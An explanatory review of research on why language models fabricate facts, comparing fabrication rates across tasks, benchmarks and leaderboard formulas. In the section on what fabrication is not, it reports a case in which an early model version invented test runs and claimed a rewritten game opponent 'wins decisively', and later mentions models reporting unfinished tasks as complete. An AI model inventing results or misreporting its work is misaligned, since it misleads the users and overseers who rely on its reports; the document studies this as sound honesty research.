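# Why task framing changes how often language models fabricate, and what that implies for honesty training

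## What is fabrication, and what is task framing?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. It fabricates when it states as fact something that neither the supplied text nor its own knowledge supports, such as an invented court case, a date with no source, or the result of a test that was never run. Most of the literature calls this hallucination. Measured rates vary widely between tasks such as summarizing a document, answering a question from memory, holding a conversation and writing code, and researchers disagree about why. The reason matters for honesty training, which aims to make a model admit what it does not know, because a model that learns to do this on quiz questions may not do it when asked for a biography.

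### One fact, four requests

When a language model fabricates in reply to a direct question, it gives a specific, plausible answer where it could have said "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong.

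Suppose instead that a user pastes in a magazine profile of Kalai and asks for a summary. The profile mentions his doctorate but not the year or the dissertation title. A made-up title in the summary would be fabrication. If the model adds the year, 2001, from its own knowledge, the case is harder, and researchers classify it in different ways.

A request for a biography doesn't mention the dissertation, but biographies usually cover education. A model can fill the gap with an invented title, surrounded by true claims. It can also leave the title out, and nobody would notice.

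Finally, a user in a chat remarks that Kalai was a doctoral student at Harvard and asks who the supervisor was. Kalai's doctorate is from Carnegie Mellon, so a model that names a Harvard professor has accepted a false assumption and invented a person or a relationship to fit it. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, use the term "presupposed falsehood" for an error assumed in a prompt about something else. They contrast this with stating the falsehood openly in the prompt and then asking for the truth.

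### What fabrication is not

*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, defines a hallucination for its graders as an unsupported real-world fact, and an error as any other incorrect output, such as a misspelled greeting. This rule treats every hallucination as incorrect, which is nearly right but misses lucky guesses. A birthday picked at random will be correct about once in 365 tries, and a grader who checks only the answer will mark it correct even though it has no more support than the wrong guesses.

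An outdated answer can be wrong without being fabricated. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The 2024 Paris Games made that answer wrong, but the model did not make it up, because it agrees with the training data. The paper contrasts this with a request to describe Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore. A reply that praises the store's collection of novels is fabricated, because it has no basis in the training data or in the world.

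In a reasoning error, the model has all the information it needs but reasons from it incorrectly. A model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50, for example, has not invented a fact about the world. Some papers still count such errors as hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list this example under "logical inconsistency", and Kalai and colleagues include a model's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Keeping reasoning errors separate seems better for comparing tasks, because otherwise any task with much arithmetic would look full of fabrication.

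Lying requires more than fabrication does. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as making a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B*, with the intent that the listener accept *S* as true. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), the liar also has an incentive, such as instructions to sell a product no matter what. A model can fabricate a dissertation title without having any belief about the real one.

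Some cases fall in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a coding session in which an early version of the model could not run code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and then reported test runs in which one new version "wins decisively". Anthropic's researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions, and the descriptions of that passage referred to an invented experiment. The model's claim was a fabrication because nothing supported it, and if the descriptions are accurate, it was also close to a lie.

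Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong picture of the world. They exclude "incentive errors", where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway. The distinction makes sense in principle, but a reader who sees only the output cannot tell the two apart. Excluding incentive errors by definition would also prejudge whether training encourages models to guess, which is an empirical question.

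Researchers also disagree about the word *hallucination*. It comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the philosophical objection that a language model misperceives nothing and is instead indifferent to truth. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred *fabrication*. Kim and colleagues keep *hallucination*, but only for confident errors. A wrong answer that opens with "I am not sure but maybe" does not count, because the reader has been warned.

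### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with the text supplied in the prompt, and factual if it agrees with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but didn't give the year of the election. A machine-written summary called it the 2016 election, which is true but unfaithful. It also named the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a politician who does not exist.

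A sentence can also be faithful to its source but false. *FaithBench* (2024), a summarization benchmark, gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful, while one that corrects it to "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination under the benchmark.

Grounding, the broader term, is the support a statement has in a source, whether a supplied document, a search result or the training data. The added "2016" is unfaithful but grounded if the year was in the model's training data. "Goldwin" has no grounding, so it is a fabrication.

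Researchers disagree about whether a summary should be marked down for adding true information that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable if they improve the summary and the background knowledge is correct. Others judge the output only against the source, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that the criteria differ between tasks.

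Liu and colleagues put the problem in a general form. Every test of fabrication assumes a reference world *W*, which fixes what counts as true; a view *V*, the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy *P*, which decides between sources that disagree. A grader breaks the output *y* into its separate claims, *C(y)*, and marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown, given the request *x*. The output hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

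$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

The choices of *W*, *V* and *P* differ by task, roughly as follows.

| Task | What counts as true | What the model can see | What wins in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | The source document | The whole document | The document |
| Answering from memory | Facts about the real world | Nothing but its own memory | The real world |
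| Answering with retrieved documents | The document collection and general knowledge | The retrieved documents, plus memory | The documents |
| Acting on a web page | The current state of the page | The page's code | The page |

In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination by the standard for summaries but correct by the standard for answers from memory.

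The formula does not count one kind of fabrication as hallucination. In another of their examples, a model says the fictional country of Freedonia has a population of two million. No document bears on the figure, so the claim is unknown rather than false and does not make the output a hallucination. It is still a fabrication in the sense above, because the model stated a number with nothing to support it.

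### Where answers come from, and who grades them

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict how text continues from a very large body of text. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date (June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1). Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model learns partly by imitating example answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and a scoring system rewards some more than others.

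In open question answering, the prompt contains no source document, so the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. In summarization, the source is in the prompt. A model with a search tool falls between the two because it has to find the right document before it can use it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores these abilities separately because a model can be good at summarizing a document and poor at recalling facts, or the reverse.

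When a model cannot recall a fact, the honest alternative to fabrication is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. Anthropic grades answers to questions like this as correct, incorrect or an abstention, but many tests have no separate category for abstentions.

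The grader is usually a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had human annotators list relevant facts for each question and label some of them essential. The judge then checks whether the answer covers the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer must pass both checks to count as accurate. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white inside the painting, when it was in black below the painting. For long answers, some benchmarks first split the text into atomic claims, single statements that a judge can check one at a time. A judge can make mistakes in either the splitting or the checking, and its verdicts do not always match those of people.

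### Task type and wording

Task framing is how a request presents the work: its type, wording, length, assumed facts and implied purpose. Task type is the kind of work, such as summarization, question answering, dialogue or code writing. The wording can change while the type stays the same. For example, *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for code, presents its requests in several styles, including documentation, a casual question and a learner's question.

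Kim and colleagues use rewording to diagnose errors. They give a model up to thirty paraphrases of each question, none of which adds hints, and also vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If the model answers correctly on any attempt, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (People answer "two", though they know it was Noah.) If every attempt fails and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. This label is provisional, because another paraphrase might still produce the right answer.

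Experiments on wording can hold the fact, the model and the grader fixed, so that any change in the fabrication rate comes from the wording. They do not show whether models fabricate less in summaries than in biographies. Comparing a summarization benchmark with a quiz gives some evidence about differences between tasks, but the two usually differ in almost everything else too, including the length of the answers, the obscurity of the facts and the grader, so a gap in their fabrication rates could have many causes.

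### Three explanations and what they predict

Part of the gap may come from measurement rather than from the models. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) considers a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the short reference text. That answer counts as a hallucination under a faithfulness label but not under a factual-correctness label. Benchmarks also calculate rates differently, some as a share of answers and others as a share of claims. If measurement explained the whole gap, regrading all outputs with one definition, one denominator and one judge would make the differences between tasks disappear.

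The grounding explanation attributes differences in fabrication rates to whether the prompt supplies the facts, as it does for a summary but not for a quiz. If this were all that mattered, two requests with the same source material, or with none, would have the same fabrication rate even if the tasks were different. A biography written from a full set of documents would be as reliable as a summary of them, and removing the documents would raise the fabrication rate by a similar amount in any task.

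The third explanation is training incentives, which Kalai and colleagues compare to the incentives of an exam. A student who gets a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank does best to guess. If post-training scores quiz answers this way but penalizes unsupported additions to a summary, the model will learn to guess on quizzes and hold back in summaries. If this were the only explanation, changing the scoring rules would change fabrication rates even if the model's knowledge and the prompts stayed the same. A model that had only been pretrained would show no difference between tasks.

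All three may be partly true, but they predict different results in a simple experiment. Suppose a model is given the four requests about Kalai's dissertation, the article it is asked to summarize contains the title and year, and one judge checks only those two details wherever they appear in the responses. If measurement were the only cause, the rate of fabrication would be the same for all four requests. If grounding were the only cause, the rate would be lower for the summary and the same for the other three. If training incentives were the only cause, the question, the biography and the chat would also differ from one another, although none of them comes with a source.

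## How much do fabrication rates differ from task to task?

A fair comparison between tasks needs the same models and, as far as possible, the same way of checking their answers. HaluEval, an early benchmark that Junyi Li and colleagues released in 2023, is divided by task but measures how well models detect planted errors. It has 10,000 examples each for question answering, dialogue and summarization. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to write plausible but false answers, replies and summaries, then tested whether language models could spot them. Because the researchers chose the number and kind of errors, the scores don't show how often a model makes such errors without being told to. HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that human annotators checked, but these don't fall into the three tasks.

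### Nine tasks under one method

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 10,923 prompts across nine tasks and checked about 150,000 responses. The models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, are now old, so the results are useful for comparing tasks rather than for judging today's models.

For each task, software splits a response into units and checks each one against a single source. For code, the units are the packages that a program imports, and the source is Python's public package index. For biographies, the units are atomic claims, and the source is Wikipedia. Summaries are also split into atomic claims, but a judge model checks only whether each claim is faithful to the original article, so a true claim that the article doesn't support counts as a hallucination.

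If $P_y$ is the set of units in a response $y$, the response's score is the share of units that lack support:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p \in P_y} \mathbf{1}[\,p \text{ is unsupported}\,]$$

A summary with ten claims, one of them unsupported, scores 0.1. A model's rate on a task is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered, so refusals don't affect it. A separate figure gives how often the model answered.

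In six of the nine tasks the model is supposed to answer. The medians here come from the individual scores of the 14 models.

| Task | What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4 | Median model | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a news article | Claims the article does not support | 3% | 4% | 2–70% |
| Writing Python code | Imported packages that do not exist | 4% | 6% | 0–7% |
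| Simplifying a text | Claims the text does not support | 5% | 9.5% | 5–47% |
| Writing a biography | Claims Wikipedia does not support | 13% | 50.5% | 13–69% |
| Counting and listing items | Items that do not belong on the list | 63% | 79.5% | 63–94% |
| Answering yes or no, with reasons | Wrong answers and false reasons | 86% | 80% | 39–89% |

GPT-4's rates run from 3% to 86%, but the two highest come from the counting prompts and the yes-or-no questions, which mostly test reasoning. One counting prompt asks how many planets start with the letter M. A third of the yes-or-no questions ask whether a number such as 7411 is prime, and another third list some flights and ask whether they connect two cities. A wrong answer to either kind is a reasoning error rather than a fabrication. The remaining third ask whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and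 a model that names a senator in response has made up a fact.

The yes-or-no questions are also lopsided. The right answer is always "yes" for the prime numbers and always "no" for the senators and the flights, so a model that said "no" every time would get two thirds of them right. This may be why RedPajama 3B had the lowest rate, 39%, despite being among the weakest models at summaries and biographies.

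Without the two reasoning tasks, GPT-4's range shrinks to 3–13%. The range is much wider for most other models. Llama 3 70B's rate was 2% in summaries and 35% in biographies, and the median rate rose from 4% to about 50%.

The gap is even larger when counted per response. GPT-4's biographies contained about 37 claims each and its summaries about 7, so a typical biography had 4.5 unsupported claims and a typical summary had 0.23. That is a twentyfold difference, compared with a fourfold difference in the rate per claim.

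The low figures are less certain than the high ones. When the researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on summaries by hand, they agreed with 91. That 9% error rate is higher than most of the models' hallucination rates in that task, so the scores can't reliably separate a model at 2% from one at 6%. But errors of that size could not turn a rate of 4% into one of 50%.

Code generation doesn't fit well with the idea that a source document keeps fabrication down. The models had no list of packages to consult, yet they invented package names about as rarely as they added claims to summaries. One reason may be that the check covers only the packages a program imports, and GPT-4 imported an average of just 1.2 per response. Some of the "hallucinated" packages, such as *my_class* and *your_project_directory*, also look like placeholders for the user to replace, which would make the true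 rate lower.

### When the right response is to decline

In the other three tasks, the model should not fulfill the request. One request is for scientific papers that support a false claim, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. Another is for information about a supposedly famous meeting between two people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The last is for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter V.

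GPT-4 described almost none of the impossible meetings, but it supplied references in 48% of cases and a list in 39%. The contrast was sharper for Llama 2 70B, which accepted one of 1,500 impossible meetings but answered 81% of the requests for references and 80% of those for lists. Declining was the right response every time, so how often the model declined clearly depended on what it was asked.

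Ravichander and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why the Llama and GPT models refuse more often than others. The prompts also differ in wording. The request for references tells the model to list them "without additional information", which discourages it from objecting to the claim, whereas the request for lists tells it to write "no response" if it cannot answer. Llama 2 70B answered both at about the same rate, so the lack of an explicit option to decline can't fully explain its behaviour on references.

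When GPT-4 did supply references, about a third of the titles were missing from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. For the other models, between 56% and 78% were missing. The researchers didn't check whether the papers that do exist were relevant to the claims they were cited for.

Alpaca 7B, a small early model, got the best overall score on references because it gave references only 3% of the time. The scoring treats any reply without references, even an empty one, as a refusal, so Alpaca may simply have failed at the task.

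### Tracing errors to the training data

Ravichander and colleagues then searched large collections of training text for the facts that the models got wrong, and sorted the errors into three types. In a Type A error, the training data contained the correct fact. In Type B, the data contained the false claim, or a true one that the model took out of context. In Type C, the data contained neither.

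The mix of types varied by task:

- **Code:** Many invented packages appeared in the training text (Type B), from 38% for the model OLMo to 72% for Llama 3 70B. Some were files private to one project, some were outdated, and some were functions inside a real package.
- **Senators:** When Llama models gave a senator the wrong college, the right one was usually in the training text (Type A).
- **Impossible meetings:** The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the story from anywhere.

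Summaries needed a different analysis because the facts are in the prompt. The researchers examined 100 unsupported statements from the better models. In 83 of them, the model had misreported something in the article, such as who performed an action. The other 17 added information from outside the article, and 11 of those came from OLMo. The few errors in summaries are therefore mostly misreadings rather than the inventions common in biographies.

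This tracing is suggestive at best. OLMo is the only model studied whose developers published its training data, so for Llama and GPT the researchers searched public collections that may resemble the real data. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the error there, especially for a name as common as *container*. The senator results are still hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. If the public collections do resemble the real data, the models were trained on the right answer but gave a wrong one.

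### Short answers, long answers and things that do not exist

The summaries and biographies above differ in whether the prompt contains a source. Bang and colleagues remove that difference by comparing 13 models on three tasks in which the model must answer from memory. They generate new questions for each evaluation, so a model cannot have memorized them.

The first task has 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as "Who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951?" The second has 250 prompts that need an answer of at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. The third has nearly 10,000 prompts about species, medicines, businesses, events and products that do not exist, and the score is the share of prompts for which the model treats the thing as real.

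This table has two columns for short questions because some models refused most of them. Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions a model attempted. Dividing by the total number of questions gives much lower rates for the models that refused most of them.

| Model | Short: wrong, of those attempted | Short: wrong, of all questions | Long: unsupported claims | Nonexistent things accepted |
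|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 43% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27% | 12% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 8% | 55% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56% | 24% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78% | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 75% | 61% | 86% |
| All 13 models | 27–85% | 8–75% | 29–62% | 7–86% |

No model was the most reliable on every task. GPT-4o ranked third on short questions (by the first column), first on long answers and tenth on questions about nonexistent things. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rates on short questions and on questions about nonexistent things, but 43% of the claims in its long answers lacked support.

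Most models did better on long answers than on the short questions they attempted, but this doesn't show that length makes them more careful. The long prompts came only from the more prominent half of the Wikipedia pages, while the short questions covered obscure pages too. A model writing a long answer can also choose which facts to mention.

Rates varied just as much within the third task. GPT-4o accepted 66% of names that the researchers made by recombining the names of real species or medicines, but only 19% of made-up businesses, events and products. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 69% and 10%. The questions differed only in the kind of name they used. Scientific names may be harder to doubt because thousands of genuine ones look just as unfamiliar.

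A model that accepts a false name sometimes invents only a few details. When asked about the nonexistent plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico and that this was about all it could confidently provide. This still counts as a failure, but inventing more details, such as a description of the petals, would have been worse.

Bang and colleagues cite a fabrication rate of 1.5% for GPT-4o on Vectara's summarization leaderboard, far below any of the model's rates when it answers from memory. They did not run a summarization task themselves, and Vectara's method differs from theirs.

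### Newer models

AI companies sometimes report results from several factuality tests in the documents they publish with a new model. These tests differ too much to measure how much fabrication rates vary between tasks, but they can show whether a model that improves on one test also improves on the others.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, separately on factual questions, multilingual factual questions, false premises and invented inputs. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of those results, the model answered 12.1% of the multilingual questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If the rest were correct, about 27% of its attempted answers were wrong. On questions with a false premise, it responded honestly 80.0% of the time, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

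Results for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are mixed. In about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Anthropic found that the model invented or misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models. It was also less likely to report unfinished tasks as complete.

On AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that models must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 1, Mythos 5.1 answered at most 21.5% of the questions incorrectly.

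The model fabricated less about material it was given than about facts it had to recall. A single honesty score would have hidden this difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on November 9, so the figures, though recent, no longer describe the latest version.

### Does a model's rate in one task predict its rate in another?

A model's fabrication rate can differ between tasks by a factor of four for strong models like GPT-4, and by more than ten for many others. Models could still rank in the same order on every task, so that the one that fabricates least in summaries also fabricates least in biographies. One test would then be enough to rank them on all tasks.

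A rank correlation measures how similarly two tasks order the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ravichander and colleagues rank models by a utility score, which on answerable tasks is the share of supported units, with zero for a refusal. Their published scores give a correlation of about 0.93 between summarizing and simplifying, which are very similar tasks, about 0.73 between summarizing and writing biographies, and about −0.46 between summarizing and answering the yes-or-no questions. The minus sign may mean little, because there are only 14 models and the yes-or-no questions are so lopsided.

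In the data from Bang and colleagues, which cover 13 models, fabrication rates on short questions have a correlation of about 0.62 with both the rates in long answers and the rates on questions about nonexistent things. The correlation between the latter two is about 0.48. These correlations are moderate, and the true figures could be quite different because several of the models are closely related.

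If wrong answers to short questions are counted as a share of all questions, their correlation with accepting nonexistent things rises from 0.62 to about 0.84, while their correlation with fabrication in long answers stays near 0.6. This is probably because short-question errors and acceptance of nonexistent things both depend on how readily a model declines to answer. A model that often says "I don't know" makes fewer mistakes on short questions and is also less likely to describe an imaginary bookstore. In a long answer, it has to decide claim by claim what to leave out, and a readiness to refuse whole questions may not help much with that.

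Two versions of Llama fit this pattern. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, but it refused only 20% of short questions, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1. It also accepted nonexistent things as real more often, 41% of the time compared with 24%. In long answers, the two had similar rates of unsupported claims, 48% and 46%.

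## How much of the difference comes from measurement?

The choice of denominator changed one of the correlations between tasks, and it matters even more on two leaderboards where people get many of the fabrication rates they quote. On the first, which tests summaries, the best model had a rate of about 3%. On the second, which tests factual questions, one of the leading models has a rate of about 69%. Much of that difference comes from how the two companies that run the leaderboards calculate the rate.

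### Vectara's flagged summaries

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs the summarization leaderboard. Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary using only the information in the article, without inferring anything. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with five invented claims counts the same as a summary with one.

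A model may also reply that it can't summarize the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the rate and reports them separately. Its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles, so a listed model could have declined up to 5% of them. That is more than the share of summaries the detector flagged for the top model.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles that models summarize for its *Hallucination Leaderboard* with more than 7,700 new ones, many of them longer and harder. One explains which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up. In August 2025 the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1% on the old articles. On the new ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all exceeded 10%. Vectara also changed its instructions slightly,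 but the new articles probably explain most of the rise, since complex articles and long ones produced higher rates within the new set too.

Vectara had a good reason to make the test harder, because the best models had bunched together at the top. It also has a commercial interest in high rates, and its announcement ends by recommending its own detector and corrector. The articles are private, so outsiders can't check the verdicts against them.

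### Artificial Analysis' wrong answers

The question-answering leaderboard is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 3,000 questions and is a newer version of the test that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.1. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which instructs models to answer only if they are confident. A judge model then sorts the responses into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

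If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main figures are:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

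Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore gets 68 right and 68 − 46 = 22 wrong, and the other 10 are partially correct or unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%, because that rate excludes the questions it gets right, but it gets only 22% of all questions wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy follows from those two numbers. If it gets *c* questions right out of 100, it gets 0.11 × (100 − *c*) wrong, and the difference has to be 54:

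$$c-0.11(100-c)=54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\frac{65}{1.11}\approx 59$$

That leaves about 5 wrong answers and 37 questions that it answered only partially or not at all. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, and Carbon is much more likely to abstain when it doesn't have the answer. Carbon's rate of wrong answers is lower by a factor of three to six, depending on the denominator.

Carbon ranks first on the net score because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so the two models would tie if a wrong answer subtracted a little over half as much as a right one added. Fable 5.1 might be the better choice for a user who can check answers easily.

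Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A change in ranking is clearer among the models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The counts in this table follow from the published accuracies, rates and net scores, and the third column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of everything not correct | Net score |
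|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |

Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate by the official formula and the lowest share of wrong answers overall. But when it does answer, it is wrong more than half the time, about as often as GPT-5. The third column is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, and the fourth shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

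A model's official rate can also rise when the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, even though it makes the same false statements as before. A knowledgeable model's high rate may therefore come from guessing on the few questions it still can't answer.

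### Swapping the formulas

Vectara's formula leaves out refusals and keeps correct responses in the denominator. Applied to the factual questions, it gives Fable 5.1 a rate of 22/90, or 24%, instead of 69%. Artificial Analysis' formula, which counts refusals in the denominator but not correct responses, would raise the rates for summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries and refused at most 5% of the articles, so its rate would be at least 39%. If the model never refused, its rate would be 100%, because every response that wasn't correct would be a hallucination.

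GPT-5 and Grok 4 were on both leaderboards in late 2025. Their official rates on factual questions were 81% and 64%, which fall to about 56% and 50% with Vectara's formula. Vectara gives their rates in summaries only as above 10%. If those rates were close to Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, a large gap remains after the correction.

The formulas still count different things. A short question usually has one answer to get wrong, while a summary contains several claims. If each of *n* claims has a probability *e* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the share of responses with at least one error is:

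$$1-(1-e)^n$$

In the nine-task comparison by Ravichander and colleagues, GPT-4's summaries had 7 claims each, with 3% unsupported, so the formula gives 19% of summaries with an error. Its biographies had 37 claims each, with 13% unsupported, so the formula gives more than 99%. The true shares would be lower because real errors tend to cluster. But counting the answers that contain any error is almost useless for long answers, because a model with 13% of its claims unsupported and a model with 50% would both have errors in nearly every biography.

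### Questions chosen because they are hard

Jackson and colleagues generated their questions automatically from authoritative sources, then used results from many laboratories' models to make sure the final set was difficult. Only 3 of 36 models got more answers right than wrong. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They warn that their groupings of models may not hold for easier or harder questions.

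Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set. Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, before the change, so that score isn't comparable with the 46 for Fable 5.1.

The unusual denominator helps here, because removing easy questions changes the hallucination rate only if the model was getting some of them wrong or declining them. Suppose Artificial Analysis removed another 20 of the 68 questions that Fable 5.1 gets right. Its accuracy would fall from 68% to 60%, and its share of wrong answers would rise from 22% to about 28%, but its hallucination rate would still be 22/32.

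The choice of which summaries to evaluate can change the rates even more. *FaithBench* took summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and kept those on which automatic detectors disagreed most. Human annotators found unacceptable hallucinations in 39% of the GPT-4o summaries it kept, while the leaderboard gave the same model a rate of 1.5%. The annotators may have been stricter than the leaderboard's detector, but most of the difference probably comes from the selection. *FaithBench* was designed to test detectors on difficult cases, so its rates don't describe ordinary summaries.

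Memorization seems to be a smaller problem. If models had learned the answers to the public questions in AA-Omniscience, they would do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

### True statements marked as errors

*FaithBench* has a separate label, "benign", for hallucinations that a reader would accept or welcome because common sense, logic or general knowledge supports them. Another label, "questionable", covers cases that people may disagree about.

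The ranking of models depends on which hallucinations are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten, with a rate of 49%, when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It fell to fifth when questionable ones were included, and to seventh, with a rate of 84%, when benign ones were added. GPT-4o ranked first when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook it when all hallucinations did. All of these models are now old.

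The annotators also found the borderline cases hard to agree on. They reached an agreement of 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent with the article or clearly bad, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With questionable cases as a third category, and benign ones grouped with the consistent summaries, agreement was 0.58. That was after a round of discussion; in the first round, when annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

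*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the rule against outside knowledge matters. It compares summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four automatic methods split the summaries into claims and check them twice, once against the source document alone and once against the source and the web.

When checkers could use only the source, human summaries scored higher than the models' on four of the five datasets, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the fifth, SciNews, a collection of research papers with summaries for general readers, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models' averaged 0.741. Once the checkers could also use the web, the human score rose to about the level of the other datasets. The writers had added true background that wasn't in the papers, which the source-only check had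 counted as errors.

SciNews was also the only dataset for which the models' instructions invited them to explain technical terms; the instructions for the other four forbade outside information. Checking a response only against the source is reasonable when the user wants nothing beyond the source, but it penalizes a good explanation when the user wants one.

Counting true additions as errors raises the measured fabrication rate for summaries, so it can't explain why that rate is lower than the rate for biographies. Correcting for this would widen the gap, but only modestly, because most of the unsupported statements that Ravichander and colleagues examined were misreadings of the article, and most of those would still be wrong if a judge checked them against real-world facts.

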